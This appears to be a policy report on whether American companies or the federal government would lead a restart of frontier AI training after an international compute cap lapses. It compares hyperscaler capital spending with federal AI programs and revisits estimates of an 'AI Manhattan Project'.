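# Would companies or the federal government lead a United States AI breakout?

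## What a breakout is and what it means to lead one

An AI breakout is a state's rapid move past the limits of an international agreement on AI development. It can happen openly, after the agreement has ended or the state has left it, or secretly, while the agreement is still in force. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means a rapid move from a permitted nuclear program to a bomb. AI has no such treaty yet, but researchers have drafted several, and whoever negotiates one will want to know how quickly each party could resume development and who would initiate it.

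The nuclear comparison only partly fits the United States. The federal government paid for the first nuclear weapons and owned the plants that made the material for them, whereas companies own most of the chips and data centers behind the most capable AI models. One might therefore claim that if an agreement ended, capital expenditure (capex) by Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI would drive the American restart, and federal funding and federal orders would be secondary. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and power equipment. "Drive" can mean several things here, and a fact that settles the claim in one sense may not settle it in the others.

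### Why proposed limits fall on compute

Most proposals to limit AI would do so by limiting compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a formal model of a pause between two rival powers, treats compute as the main input of a frontier AI developer. Other inputs are harder to police. For example, a better training method fits in a short document that can be copied without a trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized and frontier development takes thousands of them. Governments could follow new chips through a concentrated supply chain and look for existing ones through power consumption,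 mandatory reporting, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

Compute also has a convenient unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, or roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the fraction of that speed the run achieves, times the length of the run. The Nvidia H100, a common yardstick, is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand H100s working at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

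A compute cap is an agreed limit on the compute used in a training run or held by a party. A limit on individual runs is hard to check if large clusters of chips go uninspected, and a limit on holdings alone lets a developer reach the same total training compute by running fewer chips for longer. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore combines a limit on training compute with a ban on large concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities.

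Even so, a cap on training compute would limit AI development only imperfectly. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and better algorithms and data produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap would not pause AI development even if it were below the amount of compute that developers commonly use, because algorithms and data would continue to improve. This is why the draft treaty also restricts some kinds of research.

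A cap affects a breakout mainly through the chips and data centers it leaves in place. Gan divides a lab's compute among serving customers, research that trains stronger models, and safety research, and all three use the same chips. A data center serving customers on the last day of an agreement could therefore, in principle, switch to training soon afterwards. The chips and data centers working on that day are the installed base. Unless the agreement also restricted construction or customer use, that base could be much larger at the end than at the start.

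### Open and secret breakouts

An open breakout follows a lapse, which is the end of an agreement's limits through expiry, lawful withdrawal or collapse.

Expiry is the most predictable of these. Finke describes a fixed term that ends with a conference where the signatories vote on an extension. The date is public, so developers who expect the vote to fail can prepare during the final months. They can also focus their lobbying on the conference. Both give companies some influence over the restart before any limit has ended.

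Withdrawing from a treaty requires a formal act by the government. Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice, and some, including the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, require it to state the extraordinary events that led it to leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement because the fastest build of a frontier data center so far took about that long, so the signatories would have time to stay ahead of an outsider who had started to build one. Withdrawal can also be contested. The United Nations does not recognize North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

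A collapse, in which the parties stop complying, has no timetable. Existing treaties also offer little guidance on a planned ending. Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. The terms mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke would prefer that the parties raise a compute cap in steps as conditions are met. Development under a cap that all parties have agreed to raise is not a breakout, even if it is fast.

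Gan uses "breakout" only for a secret breakout, which takes place while the limits still apply. The response window then matters, meaning the time a country has to respond to a rival's secret advance before losing its lead. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during a pause even when everyone complies, so the window shrinks because a cheater would need less time to reach the frozen frontier in later years.

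Companies would face different requirements in the two kinds of breakout. After an agreement lapses, a company may raise money, sign contracts and hire for a new training run in public. While an agreement is in force, it would have to hide the run from foreign inspectors, and perhaps from its own investors and most of its staff. It would also need either the federal government's help or a willingness to deceive the government. A company that secretly exceeded the cap without the government's knowledge would not fit the definition of a breakout neatly, because it would take the country past its limit without any decision by the state. This report still includes that case because it is the clearest example of a company leading.

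### What the United States has agreed to

As of December 2026, no agreement limits how much compute the United States, or any company in it, may use to train AI. When Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025, they wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has since put forward Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. A Semafor columnist liked much of the plan but compared its picture of world leaders setting politics aside to a fairy tale.

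President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The United States and China did agree to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said that both governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

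Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The understanding concerns the use of AI in military operations and does not cap training. Bessent said in the same interview that American labs needed to keep their technological lead, which is hard to reconcile with an early cap. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

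Nobody can observe an American breakout now because no restriction is in place that could lapse. The available evidence concerns the conditions for one: who holds the money and the chips now, and how the federal government and the companies behave when they disagree.

### Hyperscalers and frontier labs

"The companies" are hyperscalers and frontier labs. Hyperscalers build and run computing facilities at the largest scale; the five that matter most for this question are Microsoft, Google (owned by Alphabet), Amazon, Meta and xAI. Frontier labs train the most capable AI models, on chips they own or rent.

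Google, Meta and xAI each build data centers and train their own leading models in them. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs that rely heavily on compute that others build. OpenAI has done much of its work in Microsoft's data centers, and Anthropic has rented from Amazon and Google. Microsoft and Amazon train models too, but so far their larger role has been building data centers and renting them out.

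The distinction affects how to read a spending record. When a hyperscaler builds a data center for OpenAI, the capital spending appears in the hyperscaler's accounts, but OpenAI chooses what to train there. Their interests can diverge after a lapse. A hyperscaler with its own models may want the chips back, and a lab with a long lease may be able to refuse. A company-led restart could therefore begin with a dispute between companies over who gets the chips already installed.

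### Four questions about leading

Four questions separate the things that "leading a breakout" might mean:

1. Who pays for the chips, the data centers and the training?
2. Who owns the chips, and who runs them?
3. Who decides when frontier training resumes and how fast it goes?
4. Who decides what the public, other companies and other governments learn about it?

The answers can be different parties. Suppose that an agreement capping training runs expires on January 1. A frontier lab wants to start a large run the next day, in a cluster that a hyperscaler built with its own cash and borrowed money. But when the United States joined the agreement, Congress passed a law requiring a federal license for any run above the cap, and that law has no expiry date. The government grants the license in April, on condition that the lab report its safety tests to the government and publish nothing about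 the model's military uses.

In this case private money paid for everything. The hyperscaler owned the chips and the lab ran them. Washington set the starting date and decided much of what became public, while the lab set the pace after the start. The funding suggests that the companies led, although Washington's control over the starting date might well suggest the opposite. If Congress had repealed the law in December, the lab would have decided when to start, even with the same funding and chip ownership.

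### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that private spending makes federal powers secondary on all four questions. The reasoning is that spending gives companies control of the installed base of chips, and whoever holds that base can restart first. The government has no comparable stock of chips, and if it fears a foreign rival, it is unlikely to order the only companies able to compete to stop. Officials also get much of their information from the companies they are meant to direct, because the companies know what their own clusters are doing.

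In the weak form, companies pay and build, but government still decides whether they may proceed. The two forms do not differ on payment or ownership, so capital spending figures cannot show which is right. Most of the dispute is about timing and disclosure.

The best evidence against the strong form would be a company that had the money and chips for a frontier run and wanted to go ahead, but stopped or waited because Washington required it. A federal order that made a company keep a result secret or disclose it against its wishes would be similarly strong evidence. The company must be reluctant, because a delay it chose for its own reasons isn't evidence of federal power, even if it credits the government's advice.

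Federal restrictions also do not all count equally. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad, AsiaOne reported. That does limit which foreign customers American firms may serve, but a government that can block chip exports may still be unable or unwilling to halt a training run in Texas.

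Either part of the weak form could be wrong. Large federal appropriations for frontier training, or federally owned clusters that supplied much of the compute, would count against the part about paying and building. The part about permission would be wrong if a company trained past a federal limit, officials knew, and the company continued without consequence.

The weak form is harder to judge when a government has the power to refuse but never uses it, because an outside observer can't easily tell whether companies need its permission. The formal models don't help much with this because they tend to assume an answer. In Gan, a government that discovers a rival's secret advance restarts development when the strategic gain is worth the added cost and risk. The model treats the country as a single player, so it doesn't address whether companies would wait for the government's signal or obey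 an order to hold back. Finke's account of expiry gives companies a larger role, with companies preparing early and pressing for the outcome they prefer. If that pressure settled the vote on renewal, the weak form would still be true, but only in the formal sense that the government had made the decision. Stronger evidence for it would be government decisions that went against the companies on something they cared about, and that held.

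## Company capital spending set against federal AI programs

Company capital spending far exceeds federal spending on AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, and xAI's parent company will add tens of billions more. Federal AI programs come to less than $20 billion a year, even on a generous count. Several things inflate the company figure, but none closes the gap. A more serious doubt is whether investors would keep financing the companies if an agreement capped training.

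### Company spending from 2024 to 2027

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of their earnings reports. In the table below, the 2024 and 2025 figures are the companies' reported results by calendar year, and the later figures for the four come from Fitzgerald. The last row covers the part of SpaceX that contains xAI.

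| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83 billion | $131 billion | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | $52.5 billion | $91.4 billion | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | about $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
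| SpaceX, AI segment | about $6 billion or less | $12.7 billion | $16.4 billion | about $69–74 billion |
| Total | about $255 billion | about $425 billion | about $226 billion | about $790–815 billion |

Microsoft's third-quarter figure is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' figures. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its guidance may not match the calendar year exactly.

The combined capital spending guidance of the four largest spenders rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion by July. It fell slightly in October, mainly because late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers led Microsoft to cut its figure by $5 billion.

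The companies have not yet given dollar figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a trillion dollars. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that Wall Street analysts also expect more than $1 trillion across the major data center operators, including $301 billion from Alphabet. The analysts' estimates have so far been too low, which suggests caution about any such number. Their first estimate for Alphabet's 2027 spending was $82 billion.

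### xAI's spending inside SpaceX

xAI no longer publishes accounts of its own. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed it in February 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, and later sold shares to the public. xAI's spending now sits in a segment that SpaceX used to call Artificial Intelligence and has renamed Super Intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

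SpaceX's AI segment spent $12.7 billion in 2025, according to the investor Tunguz's reading of the company's IPO filing. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $7.7 billion of the company's $10.1 billion total, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026), which drew on the same document. The segment spent $15.8 billion in the second quarter and $16.4 billion in the third. SpaceX then announced that it would spend $35–40 billion across all its businesses in the fourth quarter, about twice the company's third-quarter total, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (2026). If the AI segment keeps its third-quarter share of 84 percent, it will have spent $69–74 billion in 2026.

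The 2024 figure is inferred. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a small analyst's newsletter, puts the segment's cumulative capital spending at $58.8 billion through September 2026. Subtracting the spending for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 leaves about $6 billion for all earlier years.

SpaceX measures its computing capacity by the power its chips draw, excluding cooling and other losses. It had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, and on the October earnings call Musk said he would be surprised if it had less than 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Cape Fear Advisors estimated the cost from the company's own numbers. Multiplying the bottom of the fourth-quarter spending plan by AI's share of capex and dividing by the largest planned increase in capacity gives the lowest plausible price, about $22.5 billion a gigawatt. Dividing all the segment's spending to date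 by the capacity in place gives about $34.5 billion, which is too high because some of the money went into data centers still under construction. At the lower price, ten more gigawatts would cost $225 billion in 2027. That is more than any company in the table will spend this year, and SpaceX held about $90 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of September.

### Why published totals disagree

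Estimates of "hyperscaler capex" for 2026 range from about $720 billion to $957 billion, mostly because the estimators count different things. Vanguard, the fund manager, shows $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025, $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Its chart doesn't name the companies, and it labels the 2026 figure "actual" although the year was not over. The $957 billion estimate comes from TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* lists the nine companies it covers: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The last four are Chinese, so TrendForce's total doesn't measure American capacity. Subtracting Fitzgerald's range for the four largest American spenders leaves roughly $220–240 billion for Oracle and the Chinese firms together, although the two sources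 count somewhat differently.

Oracle is usually fifth in American lists, which often omit SpaceX. S&P Global (2026) and Poleg's *Hyperscaler capital expenditure, quarterly* both use a "Hyper 5" of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Using such a total for the five companies considered here would wrongly include Oracle and leave out about $70 billion of spending by SpaceX.

The companies also define capex differently. Epoch AI, a research group that builds its series from securities filings, notes that Microsoft includes new finance leases at full value, along with equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta (2026) counts only the principal it repays on such leases during the year. A finance lease is much like buying an asset on credit, so a leased data center can enter one company's figures all at once and another's over many years. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI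 Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July FactSet estimate of nearly $800 billion for 2026, which includes finance leases and customer prepayments.

Some of the forecasts differ only because they were made at different times. In May TrendForce (2026) expected the nine companies it tracks to spend about $830 billion this year, $127 billion less than it expects now. Its forecast for 2027 was about $1.3 trillion in August, according to its memory-market site DRAMeXchange, and is now above $1.5 trillion.

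### Federal money: appropriations, requests and announcements

Federal AI spending has no single budget line. Officials also tend to announce public money, private pledges and unfunded plans in similar language. Only an appropriation, a sum Congress has allowed an agency to spend, is comparable with money a company has spent.

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a national AI project. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for training scientific models and running AI agents. The order set deadlines but provided no money, leaving the work subject to available appropriations. Congress had already given the department $150 million for scientific AI models in the tax and spending law of July 2025. In December, the department announced about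 $320 million in Genesis investments. The two sums probably overlap, because the department can only announce money that Congress has already provided.

The Energy Department also has a longstanding program for advanced scientific computing, which receives about $1 billion a year and pays for the department's largest supercomputers. The department has turned to private capital for its newest AI machines. In October 2025 it announced two systems with the chip designer AMD at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, costing about $1 billion in public and private money. It also announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice would be very large for a government laboratory, but SpaceX executives spoke on their October call of bringing about 200,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 processors online each month, according to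 Cape Fear Advisors.

The department also has land. In July 2025 it chose four sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It wanted private developers to build and finance the facilities. The government contributes secure sites with possible power connections. These could be worth a good deal to a company waiting years for a grid connection, but they hardly appear in the federal budget.

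The largest federal figure is for defense, but it is also the least relevant. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. About $9.4 billion of this was for aerial drones, and only about $200 million was for AI and automation technology itself. In 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $800 million, that would equal about eight hours of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at their third-quarter rate.

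A federal total should exclude private pledges made at the White House. The best known is Stargate, which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle presented beside Trump in January 2025 as a $500 billion investment over four years. The government put no money into it. Stargate shouldn't be added to company spending either, because that would count the builders' capital spending twice.

### The ratio and the share of GDP

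The companies in the table expect to spend about $800 billion in 2026, roughly 40 times the $19 billion or so in a deliberately generous count of federal AI money. That count, which includes some money twice, covers the whole autonomy request (with drones), the Energy Department's computing program, the December Genesis money, the full value of the four Pentagon contracts, and the roughly $3.3 billion requested for AI research across federal agencies for fiscal 2025.

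A narrower count that excludes drones seems fairer here, because they can't train a frontier model. The Energy Department's computing program and the Genesis money together come to less than $1.5 billion a year, which makes the ratio of company to federal spending more than 500 to 1. Both counts omit classified programs, and defense budgets can grow quickly. But even if the autonomy line alone quadrupled, the broad ratio would still be about 14 to 1.

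US GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024 and $31 trillion in 2025, and should be about $32 trillion in 2026. Vanguard's totals equal 0.8 percent of GDP in 2024, 1.3 percent in 2025 and 2.4 percent in 2026. If GDP reaches $34 trillion in 2027, the forecast for that year would be a little over 3 percent. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each peaked at around 0.4 percent. These shares give a sense of scale but don't measure what the spending adds to GDP, since the companies import many of their chips and servers and build some of their data centers abroad.

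Federal AI budgets also leave out tax breaks. The law of July 2025 permanently restored the right to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year of purchase. A profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers can cut that year's tax bill by up to $21 billion, compared with about $4 billion in the first year of an ordinary five-year write-off. Most of this saving only postpones tax, since the company has nothing left to deduct later. Even so, in the year of purchase it may be a larger federal contribution to AI than all the programs above. It gives the government little control over AI development, because any business that buys equipment can take the deduction and officials can't attach conditions to it.

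### How much of the capex could serve a breakout

Capital spending is an imperfect measure of AI capacity, especially for Amazon. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, or about 65 percent, and much of the rest went to its retail and delivery business. Alphabet's capital spending is a better measure because nearly all of it went to technical infrastructure, of which about 65 percent was servers and networking equipment and 35 percent was data centers.

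Location also matters, because Washington has less authority over a data center in another country. The companies rarely publish a breakdown of their spending by country. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in January 2025 that more than half of the $80 billion the company planned to spend on AI data centers that fiscal year would be in the United States, so a large minority may have gone abroad.

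Customers will also be using much of the new equipment. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled in one quarter to $7.6 billion, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the rise partly to computing leases and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX lists further cloud agreements in its filing. Such contracts could keep SpaceX from using the chips for its own training after a lapse.

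Rising prices also distort the spending figures. TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's May spending outlook of $190 billion to higher component costs, which is 13 percent of the total for no extra equipment. Memory is a large part of the problem. Evertiq (2026), an electronics trade publication, reported that TrendForce expects contract prices for high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside AI chips, to rise by 70–140 percent in 2027. TrendForce expects the supply of server memory to grow by only 27 percent. Cloud companies may therefore have to raise capital spending just to buy the number of chips they had planned, and a 60 percent rise in spending would not mean 60 percent more compute.

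Capex can also understate spending on the data centers and equipment a company uses. Meta owns a fifth of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost a combined $41 billion, and will lease them when they open in 2028 and 2029. Outside investors will provide the other four-fifths, almost $33 billion. Meta announced a similar deal with the asset manager BlackRock in July, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). SpaceX received $3.9 billion of equipment in the first half of the year through financing arrangements that its capex doesn't include.

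Nobody has published the data needed to make all these corrections properly. Even if only a quarter of the $800 billion bought AI capacity in the United States usable for frontier training, that would be $200 billion, ten times the broad federal count. On any reasonable reading of the numbers, the companies pay for the chips and buildings, which supports the first half of the weak form of the claim. The ratio is very little evidence about permission, since ordering a company to halt a training run costs the government almost nothing.

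### Dependence on investors

Until recently the largest companies could pay for their data centers from the profits of advertising, software and retail, but that is becoming harder. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying its running costs and capital spending. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell 70 percent, from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Most of the drop came in the last three months, when Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a build-up of inventory for its chip business. Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, reported that Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter and that its shares dipped on the news.

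The companies are not necessarily short of money. S&P Global calculates that cash held by S&P 500 companies reached 3.3 times their annual capital spending in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom, and that they have since been drawing it down, partly to pay for data centers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October, "We can fund this plan." But a company that spends more than it earns has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares, and each of these gives outsiders more say over how long it can continue.

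SpaceX depends the most on outside financing. Its second-quarter capex was $18.4 billion, above the roughly $13 billion analysts had expected, and its shares fell. Its first bonds, $25 billion sold in June, soon traded below face value, and Tunguz (2026) found the largest discount on the longest-dated bonds. Those due in 2031 fetched about 98 cents on the dollar and those due in 2056 about 91 cents. In October bankers were arranging another $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips through a separate company, which would keep the debt off SpaceX's balance sheet. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026) cites reports of an expected yield of about 7.75 percent on debt secured by the chips and 8.3 percent on the riskiest part. Swings in the credit market then reopened talks on the price. SpaceX still appeared able to raise the money, but the terms were changing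 with investor sentiment.

Forecasts of the eventual return give lenders some reason to hesitate. The consultancy Gartner estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion by 2030 and that AI-related revenue will total at most $3.6 trillion, EconoTimes reported. Forecasters have been badly wrong about this industry before, as the analysts' estimates for Alphabet show, but even a sizable error would leave a shortfall.

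### Spending under a cap

S&P Global says investment booms end when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. A cap on training could make that happen sooner. In October, SpaceX's chief executive spoke of annualized revenue between $500 billion and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, when the company's AI segment was earning about $30 billion a year. Growth on that scale presumably requires much better models, and a cap would slow their arrival. A cap would also worry lenders who hold chips as collateral, because the resale value of the newest chips depends on demand for training. Fitzgerald says the trillion-dollar forecast for 2027 similarly assumes no serious "pacing" of the AI market.

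Under a cap, company capital spending would probably fall but not stop. If the cap restricted only training, companies could still serve existing models, and that business is growing. Jassy expects Amazon's cloud revenue to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and says that customers who spend on AI also buy more ordinary computing. The companies have also signed contracts they can't easily drop. Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. These commitments include energy and inventory as well as capex, but they are more than five times Alphabet's expected capex for 2026. Suppliers would probably hold Alphabet to much of this for several years, unless the contracts let a buyer out when the law changes.

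The length of the agreement would matter a great deal. If companies expected the cap to expire in two years, some investors might pay for chips in advance to be first at the restart. That would make little sense under a ten-year cap. Alphabet writes off its servers over six years, so any bought at the start would have no book value by the end, although some buildings would last for decades.

A collapse in company spending would not by itself put the federal government ahead. If private capital spending fell almost 90 percent from its 2026 level, back to Vanguard's 2020 figure of $97 billion, it would still be about five times the broad federal count. But federal money doesn't need to earn a commercial return. The government could pay for chips to stand idle if it wanted to keep them ready during a long agreement, and some officials' interest in taking equity stakes in technology companies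 suggests that they don't rule out public ownership. Paying for idle chips would be a new kind of expense for the government. At Cape Fear Advisors' lowest estimate, a single gigawatt of AI capacity costs $22.5 billion to build, which is more than all the federal programs above receive in a year.

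## Estimates of what a federal project would add to private building

The federal government could do far more than its current budgets suggest if it treated AI as it once treated the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That run would be about 10,000 times the size of the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, about 500 times the size of the largest at the time of the estimate, for xAI's Grok 3, and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Private spending has since grown so fast that the same federal budget would now add much less, though pooling the chips that companies already have could still add a lot.

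### How Berg and Ho reach their figure

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho define such a project as one that the government starts, that pools private compute, and that spends about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They don't predict that it will happen, and they leave open how secret it would be and how much it would rely on companies.

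One estimate puts peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $122 billion today, and on Apollo at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. But the Apollo figure covers all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives 0.4 percent for both projects and shows that Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966. A budget matching Apollo alone would therefore be about $122 billion a year and would pay for a training run half as large as $244 billion would.

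Berg and Ho assume the $244 billion is spent each year for three years, for a total of $732 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the whole lunar program at the equivalent of $338 billion over 13 years. Berg and Ho's project would cost more than twice as much in less than a quarter of the time.

The conversion from dollars to FLOP takes four steps:

1. Hardware takes 80 percent of the budget, or about $195 billion a year.
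2. A dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year and 30 percent more in each later year. Three years of purchases are therefore worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years at the starting price, or about $779 billion.
3. Multiplying $779 billion by 2.2 × 10¹⁰ gives 1.7 × 10²² operations per second. That is the rated speed of about 17 million H100s, at an implied price of about $45,000 each.
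4. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed, but using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubles that speed. The total is 1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2, or about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The timing is optimistic. A 100-day run that ends by December 31, 2027 has to start by late September, so chips that arrive in the last quarter of the third year would come too late.

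Berg and Ho check the result using Nvidia's revenue. They estimate that the AI hardware already in the United States was worth about $99 billion, and that customers would buy about $230 billion more each year if the trend continued. Together these would equal 27 million H100s, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the 40 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic of the first calculation, the total is closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹. The difference hardly matters for an estimate this rough, and the lower figure is closer to their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹.

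### The same calculation with 2026 spending

Private customers were already expected to buy the 27 million chips used in this check, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that a $244 billion budget is in line with that trend. If the government took over those purchases, the country would have about as many chips as it would have had otherwise. If the government bought additional chips, it would compete with private customers for the same supply. Berg and Ho don't account for how this would affect prices.

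Private buyers have since moved well ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, quarterly sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If 2026 sales stay on that path, the world total will pass 50 million by the end of December, with more than 35 million in the United States. The United States would have passed Berg and Ho's 27 million a year early, without a national project.

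By Berg and Ho's formula, the five companies' expected 2026 capital spending of about $800 billion would buy enough hardware, at 2026 chip prices, for a 100-day run of 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. One year of company spending would buy slightly more computing power than three years of Berg and Ho's federal budget. This is only an illustration, since the money belongs to competing companies and much of the hardware serves customers.

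Part of the $800 billion pays for things other than AI capacity in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a better figure, which puts investment in computing infrastructure inside the United States at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That is about $450 billion a year, enough for 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If only $200 billion went to usable capacity, it would buy 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about as much as one year of the federal project's budget would.

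By the same formula, an extra $244 billion a year in federal money would now raise spending by about 30 percent on the $800 billion base, or 54 percent on the $450 billion base. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, that equals three and a half to six months of growth, assuming suppliers could fill the extra orders. In 2025 the same sum would have roughly doubled the money available.

Federal money has one advantage that the formula leaves out. Epoch AI argued in a separate analysis that investors prefer to expand compute in steps, waiting to see what each step earns before paying for the next. A government could fund the next step without waiting. This might matter a good deal after a long agreement, when investors would have no recent evidence of what a larger model could earn. It would have mattered less in 2026, when OpenAI was planning to triple its compute spending to about $50 billion.

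### The gain from pooling compute

Berg and Ho estimate that putting private compute under one organization would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, even if the country built nothing extra. They think this would bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

More recent figures support a slightly smaller gain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025, covering research, training and service to users:

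| Lab | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 |
| Total | 6,127,000 |

The total is 3.5 times OpenAI's share. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate a 3.5-fold increase takes about 11 months. The individual estimates are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between frontier AI and other businesses. But Berg and Ho's estimate of "about a year" still looks reasonable.

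A larger pool is possible because the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and cloud customers' software. If 72 percent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation were in the United States, pooling all the US compute would have given one project 6.6 times OpenAI's compute. That would also have shut down a large part of the internet's advertising and many businesses' software. But the government would have had few owners to deal with, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's calculations.

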